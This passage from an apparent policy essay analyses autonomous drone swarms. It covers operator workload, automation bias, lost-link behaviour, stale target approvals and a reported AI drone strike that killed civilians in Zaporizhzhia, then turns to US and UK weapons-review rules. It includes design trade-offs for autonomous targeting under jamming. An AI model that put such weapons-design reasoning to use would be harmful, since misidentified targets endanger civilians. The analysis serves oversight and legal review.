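The best-known evidence that one person can direct a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their data comes from an exercise in November 2021 at a US Army training site built to look like a town. Two trained commanders took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct small ground vehicles and drones, some real and some simulated. They gave orders such as "surveil this building", and software picked suitable robots nearby.

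The researchers estimated each commander's total workload by combining measurements related to thinking, speech, hearing and physical effort with a model of visual workload. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range, and the commanders completed their missions. By contrast, earlier studies had found that workload rose and performance often fell as the number of ground robots increased, Adams told IEEE Spectrum.

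However, the commanders never had to recognise a real target. The organisers had put printed tags on walls and boxes, and a robot that read a tag looked up whether it stood for a hostile fighter, a non-combatant or something else. The headset then showed the right symbol. The exercise therefore tested whether a person can direct 100 robots, but not whether that person can recognise targets, which is the part of the job that takes up the 7.5 seconds.

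The 3.2% is also less reassuring than it seems. Adams said that the overload came often but lasted only a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. In three minutes of overload, 40 drones would propose 24 targets. Overload is also most likely when many things happen at once, which is when the most proposals would arrive. In a statement about delivery drones, quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step and not a final solution.

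Companies are nevertheless selling armies the same ratio of operators to drones. Janes watched a demonstration by Applied Intuition UK, built around a future armoured brigade. The aim was to have one operator supervise many drones instead of assigning a controller to each.

### What people do with wrong advice

An operator with enough time may still accept a wrong target because of automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator would make the first kind by approving a tractor that the software has labelled a howitzer, and the second by failing to look for an ambulance because the software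 had not marked one.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had 10 or 7 seconds, which is close to the time budget for 40 drones. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether they attributed it to an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing. People with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to trusting AI too much.

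Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds without time pressure | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, source extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
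| Changed their answer, source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their minds less often than the public and paid attention to how well tested the source was, which the public hardly did. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated. They suggest that military education may help, but say they cannot prove it.

The first row of the table suggests that part of what looks like better-calibrated trust among the cadets may be skill in recognising aircraft. The public chose correctly 52% of the time even without time pressure, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so many of them were close to guessing. People who can't identify an aircraft do well to follow a well-tested adviser, and the cadets had less need of advice because they were better at the task. The two groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the surveys were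 three years apart, a period in which AI changed rapidly.

Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9% of the easier trials. That figure appears to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, since 702 people, five rounds each and four AI conditions out of nine give about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 that the researchers report. The advice was correct in roughly half of them, so when the AI was wrong, people switched to its answer perhaps 18% of the time. If a drone operator did the same, she would approve about one in six of the wrong proposals that she had first judged correctly, as well as those she misjudged from the start.

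This is at best a rough guide to how drone operators would behave. The cadets looked at still pictures of aircraft that showed no people, and no lives were at stake. Operators have more practice, but they are tired and under fire, and they may see hundreds of correct suggestions before a wrong one.

That last difference matters because automation bias tends to grow as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong and the operator catches 80% of those, so errors get through in 2% of all proposals. If better software cuts the wrong proposals to 1% but she now catches only half, 0.5% get through. The result is safer overall, but the operator contributes much less to that safety, and in a new situation she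 is out of practice at doubting the software.

People can also wrongly reject a machine's advice, so a human check can add errors as well as remove them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

An army could measure this in its own operators by adding recordings of known tractors and ambulances to training sessions and comparing how many the operators approve as targets when they have 30 seconds per decision and when they have 7.5.

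### Must a person approve every target?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether control requires a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Asaro and O'Connell argue that it does. If a soldier surrenders after launch, or children walk up to a gun, only someone who looks at the scene just before the attack can respond, at least as long as software cannot. Danylo Tsvyok of Ukraine's Defence AI Centre similarly said that a human should make the final decision because civilians may be present.

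The most serious difficulty for this view is how little time a person may have to decide. A rule that a person must approve every target would still allow someone to supervise 40 drones with 7.5 seconds for each target, which permits the button-pressing that Article 36 rejected in 2015. Supporters can answer that the rule should also set a minimum time or a maximum number of drones, since approval protects nobody if there is no time to consider the target. But this would slow an army down against an enemy that has no such rule, and drones would have to abandon attacks whenever jamming cut the link. Supporters have to accept both drawbacks openly.

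Roorda argues that limits set in advance can be enough. Commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to act as they intend, and they are plainly responsible if they use it anywhere else. Militaries already rely on this reasoning for some weapons. Article 36 itself noted in its 2013 paper that ships carry anti-missile systems that fire automatically, and that supporters of these systems justify them by the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long it operates.

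Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in time or place. But they object that he takes the commander's understanding for granted. She may follow every procedure and still overestimate what the software can do, and she can't learn from any procedure who will be on the road in ten minutes.

Roorda's side can reply that the weapon could be restricted to places where little can change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Ramos's exception for high altitude and the open ocean rests on similar reasoning.

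This reply seems right for the sky and the sea, but not for towns. A commander's knowledge is unlikely to become wrong during a few minutes over open water. A town has hundreds of objects that a drone could confuse and people who move all the time, so a commander who sets limits an hour earlier can't know much about what the drone will find. Approval is most useful there, provided that the operator has enough time to look. Ukraine's published practice does not follow this pattern. An operator selects each target for the interceptors that hunt Shaheds in the air, where there is little else to hit, but the defence ministry does not make clear whether anyone approves individual targets on the ground.

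Ukraine's commanders have reasons to want both more autonomy and more control. Robert Brovdi, who leads the country's drone forces, said in October 2026 that "humanity is losing control" of this technology, according to TechRadar. He also urges allies to build up their drone forces faster. In September 2024 he predicted that Ukrainian drones would no longer need human pilots within six to eight months. Two years later most still do, so armies can still choose how many drones each operator controls.

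## What the drones do when communications are lost

An operator can approve, veto or abort an attack only while she can communicate with the drone, so developers have to decide before take-off what the drone will do when the link is lost. Engineers call this its lost-link behaviour. On a heavily jammed front, drones may use it more often than the normal procedure.

### Three kinds of loss

"Lost communications" can mean three different failures.

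| What fails | What the swarm loses | What it may still have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the operator | Approvals, vetoes, aborts and news of changes on the ground | Contact between drones, recognition software on board, a known position |
| Links between drones | The shared picture, the division of tasks, a second look from another drone | Each drone's own link to the operator |
| Satellite navigation | A reliable position, and with it the edges of the permitted area and the way home | Radio links, and cameras that compare the ground with stored maps |

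The operator link can also fail in only one direction. Video needs far more capacity than commands, so on a weak link the picture usually goes first. The operator can then still stop an attack but can no longer see whether she should. If only the channel to the drone fails, she may see a family walk up to the target and be unable to stop the attack.

In a mesh network the drones relay the operator's messages, so a drone that loses contact with its neighbours may also lose contact with the operator. Without satellite navigation, the drones' estimates of their own positions can drift by different amounts. Two drones can then report one howitzer as two guns in different fields, and the swarm may send a drone to each. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, expects that jamming will eventually make satellite navigation impossible over all of Russia, according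 to Gwara Media (2026). Ukraine's long-range drones would then need another way to navigate to their targets.

Some drones fly without communications from launch. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov describes an AI version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, that has no antenna, control channel or satellite navigation and finds its way by camera.

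### Four behaviours, from the safest to the most dangerous

The safest thing a drone can do is land or fly home. The military drawback is serious, because the enemy can then stop every attack by jamming. A returning drone can also lead the enemy to its crew, and one that lands where the enemy can recover it gives them a recognition model to study. The danger to civilians is small, but an armed drone could still land near them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that an AI Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July 2026 had an extra detonation circuit, which fires when someone opens the top cover. The circuit is meant to destroy the drone before Ukrainian specialists can examine it, but it would also fire if a civilian opened the cover. Flying home also requires a known position, so it may be impossible if satellite navigation fails at the same time.

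A drone can instead circle and wait for contact to return. This drains its battery and makes it an easier target, and it achieves nothing if the jammer stays on. The danger to civilians is low while the drone circles, but after that it depends on what the developer has programmed the drone to do when its battery runs low. A drone that regains contact should also require approval again, because the scene may have changed.

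If drones that lose contact continue to targets already approved, the army can still carry out most of the attacks that jamming would otherwise stop, and it gives up only the ability to call them off. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance now lets Ukrainian drones hit their targets after the operator has lost contact. Short-range first-person-view drones received this guidance on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The danger to civilians grows with the time between the loss of contact and the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, but one that loses its link 20 kilometres from the target flies on for 12 minutes.

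The most dangerous behaviour is for a drone to keep searching and choose a new target. Jamming the radio then does not prevent any attacks, although the army may waste weapons on wrecks and decoys or hit its own vehicles. The danger to civilians depends on where the drone is. If 100 drones lost contact over the town in the earlier example and each attacked the first object it marked, about 93 would attack the wrong thing, compared with about 11 near the trenches.

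Ukraine reportedly tried this behaviour in combat. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described ten drones that had no communications link and used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died and quotes Kokhanovskyy on what happens in the selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". On that description, the safety of civilians depended entirely on whoever chose the area. The software may have been good at telling soldiers from farmers, but these accounts give no evidence either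 way.

Developers can also chain these behaviours. A drone might finish its attack if it already has the target in view and is less than 20 seconds away. Otherwise, it would wait two minutes and then fly home. Jamming would still help the enemy, but not in the last few hundred metres, where it is often heaviest.

### How an approval goes stale

An operator approves one object, in one place, with certain people and buildings around it. All of this can change after she loses contact.

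Take a lorry that can drive at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. If nobody can see it for *t* seconds, it may be anywhere inside a circle with this area:

area = π × (15 × *t*)²

After a minute the lorry can be up to 900 metres away, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2.5 square kilometres. Doubling the time quadruples the area.

| Time since anyone saw the lorry | Greatest distance | Area it could be in |
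| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0.07 km² |
| 30 seconds | 450 m | 0.6 km² |
| 1 minute | 900 m | 2.5 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 10 km² |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 64 km² |

A lorry that has to stay on one road is easier to find, since after a minute it must be somewhere on a stretch of 1.8 kilometres. But the drone still has to tell it apart from other lorries, which is harder than recognising a lorry. Suppose there are four similar lorries in every square kilometre. The circle after one minute then contains about ten of them besides the right one. A detector that identifies lorries perfectly but cannot tell them apart has about a one in 11 chance of choosing the approved one. In effect, the operator approved one vehicle, but the drone now has permission to attack any vehicle of that class, and the software selects the target. This can happen quickly, since the tracker that Kostiv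 and colleagues built for Ukrainian drone video lost vehicles that were out of view for more than a couple of seconds.

If the drone keeps the lorry in view the whole time, it avoids the problem of mistaken identity. The surroundings can still change, as they can around a howitzer that never moves. Suppose nobody was near the howitzer when the operator approved the attack, and civilians arrive at random at an average rate λ. A commander who accepts a probability of at most *q* that someone has arrived since then should let the approval expire after

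*t* = −ln(1 − *q*) ÷ λ

With *q* at 5%, the approval lasts 92 seconds if there are two arrivals an hour, but only three seconds if there is one a minute. A limit of a minute and a half is therefore defensible on a quiet road but too long on a busy street. The formula is somewhat too strict, since some of the people who arrive will leave again. It also leaves out changes in the target, such as a crew that climbs out and surrenders.

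The clock should start from the time of the last picture the operator saw. In the earlier example with 40 drones, a proposal waited 12 seconds on average before she looked at it, and she took another six seconds to review it. If the drone had sent a still picture, that picture would already be 18 seconds old when she gave her approval.

An expiry time works without radio because it needs only an onboard clock, but an area limit depends on knowing the drone's position. If a drone without satellite navigation drifts undetected in the wind at three metres a second, its position is off by 180 metres after one minute and 900 metres after five. In less than three minutes, that error could put it over a village 500 metres outside the permitted area. Software can allow for this by shrinking the permitted area as the possible error grows. It can also use stored maps to correct the drone's estimated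 position, although fresh snow may make that harder.

Expiry matters most when a commander changes her mind. Suppose she learns that medics have reached the gun and orders the drone to turn back. If the link is down, the order cannot reach the drone, and she may not know whether the drone received it, because the confirmation uses the same link. Only an approval that expires by itself can end the attack without a radio signal, and the drone can continue attacking against her wishes for at most the time left on that approval.

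That safeguard limits the drone's range. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with a 90-second approval can reach a target up to 2.5 kilometres away. Longer flights need a fresh approval on the way, which the enemy can block by jamming. No design removes this conflict, because if a drone attacks only while its commander can still stop it, anyone who cuts the link can stop it too.

### When a swarm splits

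Six drones are each flying to one approved target when jamming in a valley splits them into two groups of three. Neither group can tell whether the other three drones have crashed or only lost contact.

If the software treats silent drones as lost, each group will take over the other's three targets once it has finished its own. Drones that carry several bombs could make 12 attacks on six targets. If the software treats the silent drones as still flying, it avoids duplicate attacks, but no drone will attack their targets if the enemy has shot them down.

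Engineers of large computer networks usually solve this problem by letting a group take over tasks only if it contains more than half of the original members, so two groups can never both qualify. If six drones split into four and two, the four carry on and the two have to stop. If they split into three and three, neither group may reassign tasks. The same happens if the enemy shoots down three drones, even if the other three are in perfect contact. The larger group also has to be sure that the smaller one has stopped. If every assignment expires after 60 seconds without renewal, the larger group can wait slightly longer than that before taking over the tasks. That wait is easy to accept for deliveries, but may be too long for a unit under fire.

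The two groups may also act on different orders. Suppose the operator cancels the attack on a gun beside a farmhouse and her message reaches only one group. The other group still attacks. If the groups regain contact before the attack, the one that missed the cancellation may pass its old approval to the other. Software that keeps whichever message arrived last would then reinstate the attack. Numbering the orders when the operator sends them prevents this, as does a rule that a cancellation overrides every earlier approval.

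Even with identical orders, the groups can have different information about the scene. One may have filmed an ambulance stopping next to the gun, while the other has only the gun on its map. The second group could then hit the ambulance even if each of its drones worked as its developers intended.

Small swarms have the same problem. Ukraine usually sends three drones, so any split in the group leaves at least one alone. If the reconnaissance drone is cut off, the two bombers must either attack using outdated information or abandon the attack. It is not clear from published accounts of these missions which they do.

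### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Ukrainians had some warning of this attack. On 3 July, Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* that, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was now using the AI Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. He added that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer protect people.

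Three days later, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the city from the morning onwards, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Operators had sent a group of about six towards one station, 14 kilometres from the front line. None of them transmitted a radio signal. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes how one dived towards the station but failed to get round a building next to it. It crashed into an apartment block and blew up close to people who had taken shelter there. Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

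This account comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Reports on the day of the strike differed from it. In *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, Шподарева (2026) cited officials as saying that the drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, killing two people and injuring nine. The death toll could have risen because another victim died later. The difference in the place of impact is harder to explain. The officials may have been imprecise or mixed up two strikes, since Russia attacked more than one station that day.

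The Times relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The Russian news site Meduza lists their evidence, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

| Finding | Evidence | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three civilians died | Ukrainian officials and the Times named them | Established |
| Drones of this type had a camera and an Nvidia computer, but no antenna for an operator | Reporters saw the wreckage of two, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computer was its product | Established for those two drones |
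| None of the six drones transmitted | Ukrainian investigators' account | Reported, without published recordings |
| Developers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain objects | Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted code | Reported, without published code |
| The fatal drone chose propane tanks as its target | The code, and the drone's flight towards a petrol station | Inferred |

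The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* dates those two to earlier attacks. It also points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because a drone flying a fixed route to a fixed point needs no antenna either. The case that the fatal drone chose its own target therefore depends on the code, and on the assumption that it carried the same code as the others.

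That assumption is reasonable. In its summary of the Times investigation, Rzeczpospolita cites local services who said the targets of such drones included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. Gwara Media reports that another type of Russian AI drone attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. But one side in the war has handled almost all the physical evidence, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, called this the first documented case of its kind, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she said this would be so if the findings are confirmed.

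Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that developers had trained the software in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If he is right, a weapon like this does not need a large archive of combat footage. A propane tank has a simple, fixed shape, so it is easier to simulate than a camouflaged howitzer.

If the investigators' account is correct, the cause was probably a steering failure in the last seconds rather than a false positive. The software had a class of object to look for, the station probably had objects of that class, and the drone flew towards them. The software may instead have locked on to something on the apartment building. Only the drone's own video could rule that out, and the explosion probably destroyed it.

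Better steering might not have saved anyone, because a direct hit on propane tanks at a city petrol station could easily have killed more than three people. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would have needed more than eight minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front, so the people who launched it could not know who would be near the tanks when it arrived. The class "propane tank" contains no information about that either. The more serious failure was therefore the human decision to send drones trained to attack fuel tanks into a city with no means of calling them back, which would have been just as dangerous with flawless recognition. This drone never had a communications link, so the failure was not caused by losing one.

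Ukraine is testing weapons with the same kind of autonomy. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said its forces were using Russian-annexed Crimea to try out systems that select targets independently, Meduza reports. By late August, no deaths had been reported from attacks by these systems.

### A clause that is no longer in the American directive

The United States once had a written rule for lost communications. The November 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required designers to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that situation, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone could still land, wait or finish an approved attack.

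The sentence does not appear in the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy at the time, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

He was largely right about lost links. The old clause was a condition for using a simpler approval process, and a weapon that did not meet it could still go to senior officials for review. The current directive has much the same effect because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails therefore has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior approval.

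Still, the old clause had a practical advantage because it specified what engineers had to prevent in a particular situation, and anyone could test it by switching off the radio. The definition, which was also in the 2012 version, depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. That is harder to check when the problem comes from a default setting that nobody thought about.

One rule in the current text bears on stale approvals. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A drone without a link cannot obtain input, so in that case it has to stop. But while it is still within the intended time and area, the rule does not require it to stop merely because it has lost the link. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure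 that designers must prepare for, but adds that reducing the risk does not mean "never engaging targets".

Under the directive's definitions, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a model of tank. A drone that loses its lorry and attacks any one of 11 similar lorries has therefore gone beyond what the operator selected. The directive does allow weapons that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Finding only those targets is realistic a few seconds after the last sighting, but after a minute the seeker might have to search 2.5 square kilometres.

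The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the latest version was still the one from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days to keep pace with AI (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text had become public by early December.

### Can a swarm keep working without choosing targets?

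The UK Ministry of Defence wants swarms under decentralised control that "keep working when communications are degraded". The 2012 clause in American policy does not bind British companies, but it is a useful standard for judging this request because it sets a clear limit at the choice of a new target.

The two are compatible if "working" includes everything except that choice. A swarm that carries supplies has no difficulty. An armed swarm without its operator could still navigate, map, share sightings and send one drone back to restore contact by relaying messages. It could also complete attacks that a person had approved, as long as the approvals had not expired. If the enemy shot down the drone assigned to an approved gun, another could take over, because the operator had selected only the gun. The replacement would have to find the same gun in time and check that nobody had walked up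 to it.

The two conflict if the swarm is supposed to keep finding new targets. The ministry does not rule this out in its list of requirements, which includes drones that change their "routes, priorities and behaviours" as the battle changes. The American clause would allow a swarm to reorder targets that a person has approved, but not to add new ones. The ministry also promises that human involvement will "always" be appropriate. Once the link is lost, the only human involvement is what people did beforehand. So either the ministry accepts limits set before launch as enough, or its swarms will have to stop selecting targets when they lose contact.

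Stopping attacks when communications are lost is a real military disadvantage. If approvals last 90 seconds, a jammed swarm would run out of approved targets almost immediately and could then only observe, while a Russian swarm without this restriction would keep attacking. This is a serious argument for letting a jammed swarm keep attacking over a trench line, where most vehicles are military and operators would have approved most of the attacks anyway. The argument is much weaker over a town, because most of the attacks the restriction prevents there would hit the wrong objects.

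Whichever rule the ministry chooses, it could write it into the contracts and test it cheaply. In simulated missions, testers would cut the operator link at random moments, sometimes also cut links between the drones or disrupt satellite navigation, and count the attacks on objects that nobody had approved. By the earlier calculation, 300 independent missions without such an attack would put the rate below about 1% for missions like those in the test.

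## Approval, legal review and investigation after an error

A swarm can pass every accuracy test and a lost-link test and still be unlawful to use. Somebody has to decide whether the error rates in the test reports are good enough for a particular use, and international law assigns part of that decision to a weapons review.

### What a weapons review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, buys or adopts. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Ukraine and Russia. The United States and Israel are not, though American policy also requires legal reviews. The treaty sets no procedure for a review and does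 not require a state to publish the result.

In the legal review of a drone with an ordinary explosive charge, the hardest question is usually whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective. If they can't, the weapon is indiscriminate and nobody may use it. For a drone with recognition software, the answer depends on where it is used. In the earlier example, the software correctly identified 89% of the objects it marked near the trenches, but only 7% of those it marked in a town. A reviewer could let the drone select its own targets along a trench line but require a person to approve each one in a town. No treaty sets a minimum precision, so the reviewer has to judge whether 89% is enough, which depends on whether the other 11% are wrecks or civilians.

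A state also has to decide what to review. Avengers only marks objects on a screen, but artillery crews may act on what it marks. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Article 36 probably already covers such software, since it applies to means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. A state that reviews only the aircraft and its warhead leaves out the software, which is the part most likely to pick the wrong target.

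### What a British reviewer can learn about Ukrainian data

British companies may train models in Avengers Labs but may not download the frames, so a British reviewer receives a finished model without the pictures it learned from. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British guidance expects suppliers to document the model and also to provide data cards, which describe the training data, and system cards, which record the risks of the whole system. A company can't write a reliable data card for pictures it has never seen, so Ukraine's defence ministry would have to supply much of the content.

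| What the reviewer needs to know | Who can find out |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the labels include civilians, medics and civilian vehicles | Ukraine's ministry, from its full list of classes |
| How often annotators confused similar objects, such as tractors and guns | Ukraine's ministry, by having a second team label a sample |
| Which seasons, regions and cameras the footage covers | Ukraine's ministry, which could release totals without naming places |
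| Whether the test flights were kept separate from the training flights | The company, if the ministry gives each flight a code |
| How often the finished model marks civilian objects | The company or the reviewer, using their own pictures |
| Which threshold the drone will use | The company |

The error rate on civilian objects matters most, and measuring it requires no Ukrainian data. If mislabelled training data has caused the model to classify tractors as artillery, a British test with enough tractors will reveal the error. It won't reveal errors on objects the testers didn't think to include, so the reviewer also needs to know what the training data contained. The two governments have promised "shared assurance", which could allow a British inspector to examine a sample of frames inside Ukraine's training environment without copying any, but their declaration does not oblige Ukraine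 to permit this.

### When a retrained model needs a new review

Article 36 does not define "new". The Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. Taken literally, this advice could require a weekly legal review of any model that engineers retrain that often.

The American directive on autonomous weapons has a more detailed test. The Department of Defense requires a fresh senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Applied to drones like those in Ukraine, the test would probably give these answers:

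| Change | New senior review? |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining on recent footage, with the same classes and area of use | Usually not, if the model behaves much as before |
| Adding propane tanks to the list of targets | Probably, because the targets change |
| Sending unchanged software from the trenches to a town | Probably, because the environment changes |
| Lowering the threshold | Unclear, since the directive does not mention thresholds |
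| Letting a drone choose targets that an operator used to select | Yes, unless an exemption applies, because it becomes an autonomous weapon |

Moving the swarm to a town requires a review even though its software has not changed. Changing the threshold for marking targets is a harder case, because a unit might be able to lower it in seconds and cause the system to mark many more wrong targets.

Small updates can also add up. If reviewers accept any update that raises the false-positive rate by no more than a tenth of its current value, ten updates can raise it from 1% to 2.6%. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the one they originally approved, as the directive's wording implies, rather than with the previous version. It would be practical to approve a range of changes in advance. This approval would cover new versions that pass a fixed test and are meant for the same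 targets and the same kind of place. Any other version would need another legal review.

The Pentagon has taken a similar approach to weapons that shoot down drones, but with more emphasis on speed. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum under which the services do not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of getting the information they need. Officials who refuse a request to use such a system must document their reasons and submit them to a central task force. This gives officials a reason to approve requests, which is less worrying for a weapon aimed at drones than for one that looks for people.

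### The British rules

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), and apply to every defence project that includes AI. In it, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. Each defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and projects with serious legal or ethical risks go to a senior committee or to ministers, according to *The UK's AI Principles*, a discussion tool for project teams.

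JSP 936 does not list permitted and forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out responsibly, but considers it much more likely that developers can find an acceptable way. This flexibility makes sense for supply drones, but it makes a drone that selects its own targets in a town difficult to review, because reviewers have to show what is wrong with each design instead of pointing to a rule.

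The document uses stronger language than the September competition for swarm software. It bases British policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". A company bidding in the competition therefore can't assume that just any human involvement will be enough. But the cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how to comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

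The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The policy behind it may be changing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop", which may be true but doesn't affect whether a British drone would find the right target. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

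### The American directive and its overdue update

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, but it sets no maximum error rate. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that someone will monitor changes in the environment and the data, and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. This monitoring should catch changes such as snow and new camouflage.

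Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects. An interceptor that protects a base from Shahed drones would probably be exempt, but a drone that finds and attacks artillery by itself would not.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the legal review, which another part of the directive requires. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in an unclassified document. They add that the Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. In 2023 officials repeatedly declined to name publicly any weapon that had been through the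 review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires an annual review of the directive, in addition to the update due in September. That update was still not public in early December, so it can't be compared with the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have changed its policy without publishing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing Bloomberg's reading of the document, reports that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. If the directive has changed, Congress should know before the public does, because the law requires a briefing within 30 days.

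People who know the directive disagree about how dangerous a quick rewrite would be. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary in a letter (Gallego, 2026) how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, is less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

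A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The published text does not require this, and it describes how officials may approve weapons that work without an operator in the loop. The update will affect more weapons if the Pentagon's plans succeed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for unmanned weapons should begin operating by October 2027.

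### Ukraine's rules and the talks in Geneva

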